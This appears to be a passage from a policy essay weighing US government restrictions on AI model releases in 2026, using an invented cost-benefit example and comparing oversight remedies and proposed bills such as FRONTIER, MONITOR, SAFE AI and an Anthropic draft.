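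### What the formula leaves out

Officials rarely have a single number for m. Suppose, still with invented figures, that they think there is a one-in-five chance that m is 80% and that it is otherwise zero. The average is 16%, below the break-even point, so a full restriction would cost more than it is worth. But if a test could show which case was true, they could restrict the model only when m was 80%, for a net benefit of $220 million. A one-in-five chance of that benefit is worth $44 million, so they could justify spending up to that amount on a test, including the cost of holding the model back while it ran.

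The best defence of what officials did with GPT-5.6 is probably that a pause can be reasonable before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, as long as somebody uses the pause to find out. CAISI did test GPT-5.6 during those 13 days, but because the results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have changed anyone's mind.

A single figure for H also obscures rare catastrophes. A 1% chance that misuse causes $1 trillion of damage adds $10 billion to the average, as much as the whole of H in the example. Some of those harms, such as a pandemic, are permanent, whereas a company can switch a hosted model back on within a day. That favours caution when the danger is extreme and the evidence is poor. Without limits, though, this argument would justify restricting any new model for as long as someone could imagine a disaster. Restrictions can also cause permanent harm, for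 example if a hospital suffers an attack that a restricted model would have helped prevent.

The formula also weighs the loss of a right like any other harm, which US courts may not do. Mark and Scher argue that restricting access to a model would count as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts would probably allow this if the procedure protects the developer. Secrecy orders on AI research would face a much harder test, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech at all, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

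### How far to trust officials

Outsiders have the most reason to trust officials' estimates of p. An intelligence agency might learn that a hostile group has chosen a target, has tried to get a particular model and lacks only the skill that the model would supply. In the invented example, if this intelligence raised p from 5% to 50%, the break-even m would fall from 25% to 2.5%. The agency could not publish the information without exposing its source, outsiders could not discover it by testing the model, and the agency might have only hours to act.

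Secrecy also has some historical support. Mark and Scher note that the Atomic Energy Act made much nuclear research secret by law, and that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon. They acknowledge that building a bomb also requires a lot of infrastructure. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model may need only an account or a download, so secrecy about AI would have to work without that barrier.

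Estimating m, however, doesn't require secret intelligence. Anyone with access to the models and the jailbreak can measure how much one model adds to the others. Estimating C doesn't require it either, and customers and security teams often understand C better than officials do. A high p also can't make up for a very low m. Even if serious misuse were certain, restricting a model with an m of 1% would prevent only $80 million of expected harm in the example, at a cost of $100 million. So officials who know something alarming about an attacker still need to show that the restricted model would help that attacker more than the alternatives would, and they can usually show that without revealing the intelligence.

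The record of 2026 also gives reasons for doubt. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in May some officials were phasing Anthropic's models out of government while others were trying to give agencies more access to Mythos. Hours before the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, one of its officials emailed Dario Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, according to a court exhibit quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*. They were still negotiating small points of wording. If the Pentagon believed Anthropic might sabotage its systems, it is hard to see why it would have been about to sign a deal with the company.

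The Pentagon made those decisions, so they don't prove that Commerce's reasons were equally thin. An appeals court has also accepted that the Pentagon could cite national security to exclude Claude. But the email and the nearly empty file behind the Pentagon's case gave outsiders a rare look this year at the reasoning behind a security decision about AI, and should make them less confident in decisions whose reasoning is withheld. The Cato Institute, which opposes much regulation, calls the small number of known facts about the June order "a troubling sign from a rule of law perspective".

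Even if every official were careful and honest, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence for a restriction was strong or weak if officials withheld their reasons in both cases. Outsiders then could not correct an honest mistake, and officials would have less incentive to check their work before they act.

Taken too far, this would rule out all secret decisions, including ones that nearly everyone accepts. Countries usually address this by having someone outside the chain of command check the decision, such as a judge, an inspector or a cleared legislator. That person needs to be independent, and being outside government does not guarantee that. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that even CAISI's tests are not free of industry influence. It also notes that METR, one of the best-known independent testers, depends on AI companies for early access to models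 and receives computing credits from them. Amazon, whose report also came from outside government, competes with Anthropic.

It seems reasonable to trust officials for a few days when they say they have urgent intelligence about an attacker. There is much less reason to trust an unexplained claim that a model adds serious risk, or to trust either claim for months. The EFF, a digital-rights group that sees the June order as a threat to free speech, accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited rules. It objects that officials imposed these rules on their own, without clear and fair standards.

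### What each remedy would reveal

Several proposals would let more people check a restriction without publishing everything behind it. They differ a great deal in who would learn what.

| Remedy | Who would learn more | What they would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria with secret tests | Everyone | Which rules officials apply | The test questions, and whether officials applied the rules correctly |
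| Unclassified summaries | Everyone | The kind of danger, the models compared and the result | Attack details and intelligence |
| Cleared outside reviewers | A few specialists | The tests and the full results | Nearly everything, unless reviewers can publish a verdict |
| Closed briefings | Some members of Congress and their staff | The officials' account, perhaps with intelligence | The same account, from everyone else |
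| Time limits | Everyone | Whether officials think the order is worth renewing | Their reasons, unless renewal requires written findings |
| Court review | The judge and the company, and partly the public | The file behind the decision | Classified parts of the file |

Published criteria would help companies most. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water utility could then find out whether to apply, and a rejected company could see whether officials had treated a similar company differently. But criteria alone wouldn't have settled the June dispute, because both sides could have agreed that a serious jailbreak justifies a restriction and still disagreed about whether this one was serious.

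An unclassified summary comes closest to letting outsiders judge whether a restriction is proportionate. Officials would only need to publish the general type of task, which other models they tried, and how often each succeeded. None of that would tell an attacker how to repeat the jailbreak. It might not take long either, since CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 about a week after its launch. A similar report on Fable 5 could have come out well before the end of the 18 days.

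Readers of a summary still have to trust whoever wrote it, which is why outside reviewers are useful. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using existing government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. However, the Pentagon would choose the reviewers, and many of these centres depend on it for funding. That would be awkward in a case involving Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon at the time of the June order. Letting a different department or a committee of Congress choose one of the reviewers would help.

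Closed briefings are a good way to share evidence about p. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June offered to hear his answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy was not a good reason to refuse them. A legislator who left such a meeting unconvinced could press officials and propose a law, but often could not tell the public what was wrong.

Time limits force officials to reconsider a restriction. Rasser proposes giving an agency 72 hours to check an urgent claim. The agency could then impose a temporary order, but it would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. He expects 72 hours to be enough because the agency would be checking only one claim about a model it had tested before release.

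Under that timetable, a 72-hour check beginning on the evening of June 12 would have finished on June 15, which might have prevented most of the shutdown. But the 30-day deadline would have fallen in mid-July, two weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls. Unless the law required a written determination even after an order ended, officials could avoid explaining themselves by withdrawing the order before the deadline.

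Deadlines can also be too short. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that testers and a developer may disagree about how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, and that even agreed fixes take time to reach users. It doubts that 30 days is enough. It also points out that nobody has clearly said who settles these disagreements.

Court review can reveal the most, because a judge can make the government produce its file. But someone has to sue, and the case has to last long enough for the judge to get the file. Lutnick withdrew the June order a week after Legion sued, and export law would have limited what the judge could ask even if he hadn't. A new law could allow ordinary court review of restrictions on AI models and require officials to give the court their file within days of issuing an order, even if they have since withdrawn the order.

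### What the 2026 bills would require

None of the main proposals had become law by early December. Three come from members of Congress, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The fourth is a draft that Anthropic circulated to legislators and that *Politico* published in October.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
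| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | The government | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by refusing approval | The developer must win approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Models must meet government standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who can certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Commerce must prove its case to the judge |

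The proposals differ most on who bears the burden of proof. MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, would keep a model off the market until the government approved it, so uncertainty would tend to count against the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, it would count against the government. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would have to present a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

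Anthropic's draft would also require the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public (C in the formula). Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that it does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would probably consider both, since Commerce would be arguing that the model was dangerous. Still, the wording is lopsided in favour of a company that had just lost two models to a government order. Anthropic has said that it will revise the draft's provisions on state law, and has suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

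SAFE AI comes between these two. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This standard is close to the first part of the test that Mark and Scher describe for secrecy orders on research, but does not require irreparable harm. The jailbreak that Anthropic described would probably not meet it, though one that unlocked the whole model might well. The sponsors also promise due process, which would be an improvement on the June letter to Anthropic.

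The bills do more to require disclosure from companies than from the government. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues proposed in July, would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). SAFE AI's sponsors likewise list safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from developers. These measures would help outsiders estimate how dangerous a model is, but to judge whether a restriction is proportionate, they would also need the government's findings. Rasser's proposal to require unclassified findings addresses that need more directly than the sponsors' summaries do.

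Who does the testing affects how far anyone could believe those findings. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the group Fathom, praises FRONTIER for creating a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that if evaluators can certify themselves, as in Anthropic's draft, they will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Licensing them, or making them pay for bad audits, would reduce that risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

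Government testers would need far more money, however. Rasser puts CAISI's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. A requirement to test every frontier model would achieve little if the testers could not keep up with new releases. It could also cause long delays if companies had to wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model.

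SAFE AI also has a timing problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A secretary could therefore halt a model before the bill's evaluators and safety standards were in place. Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring a written, independently checked finding for every emergency order from the first day.
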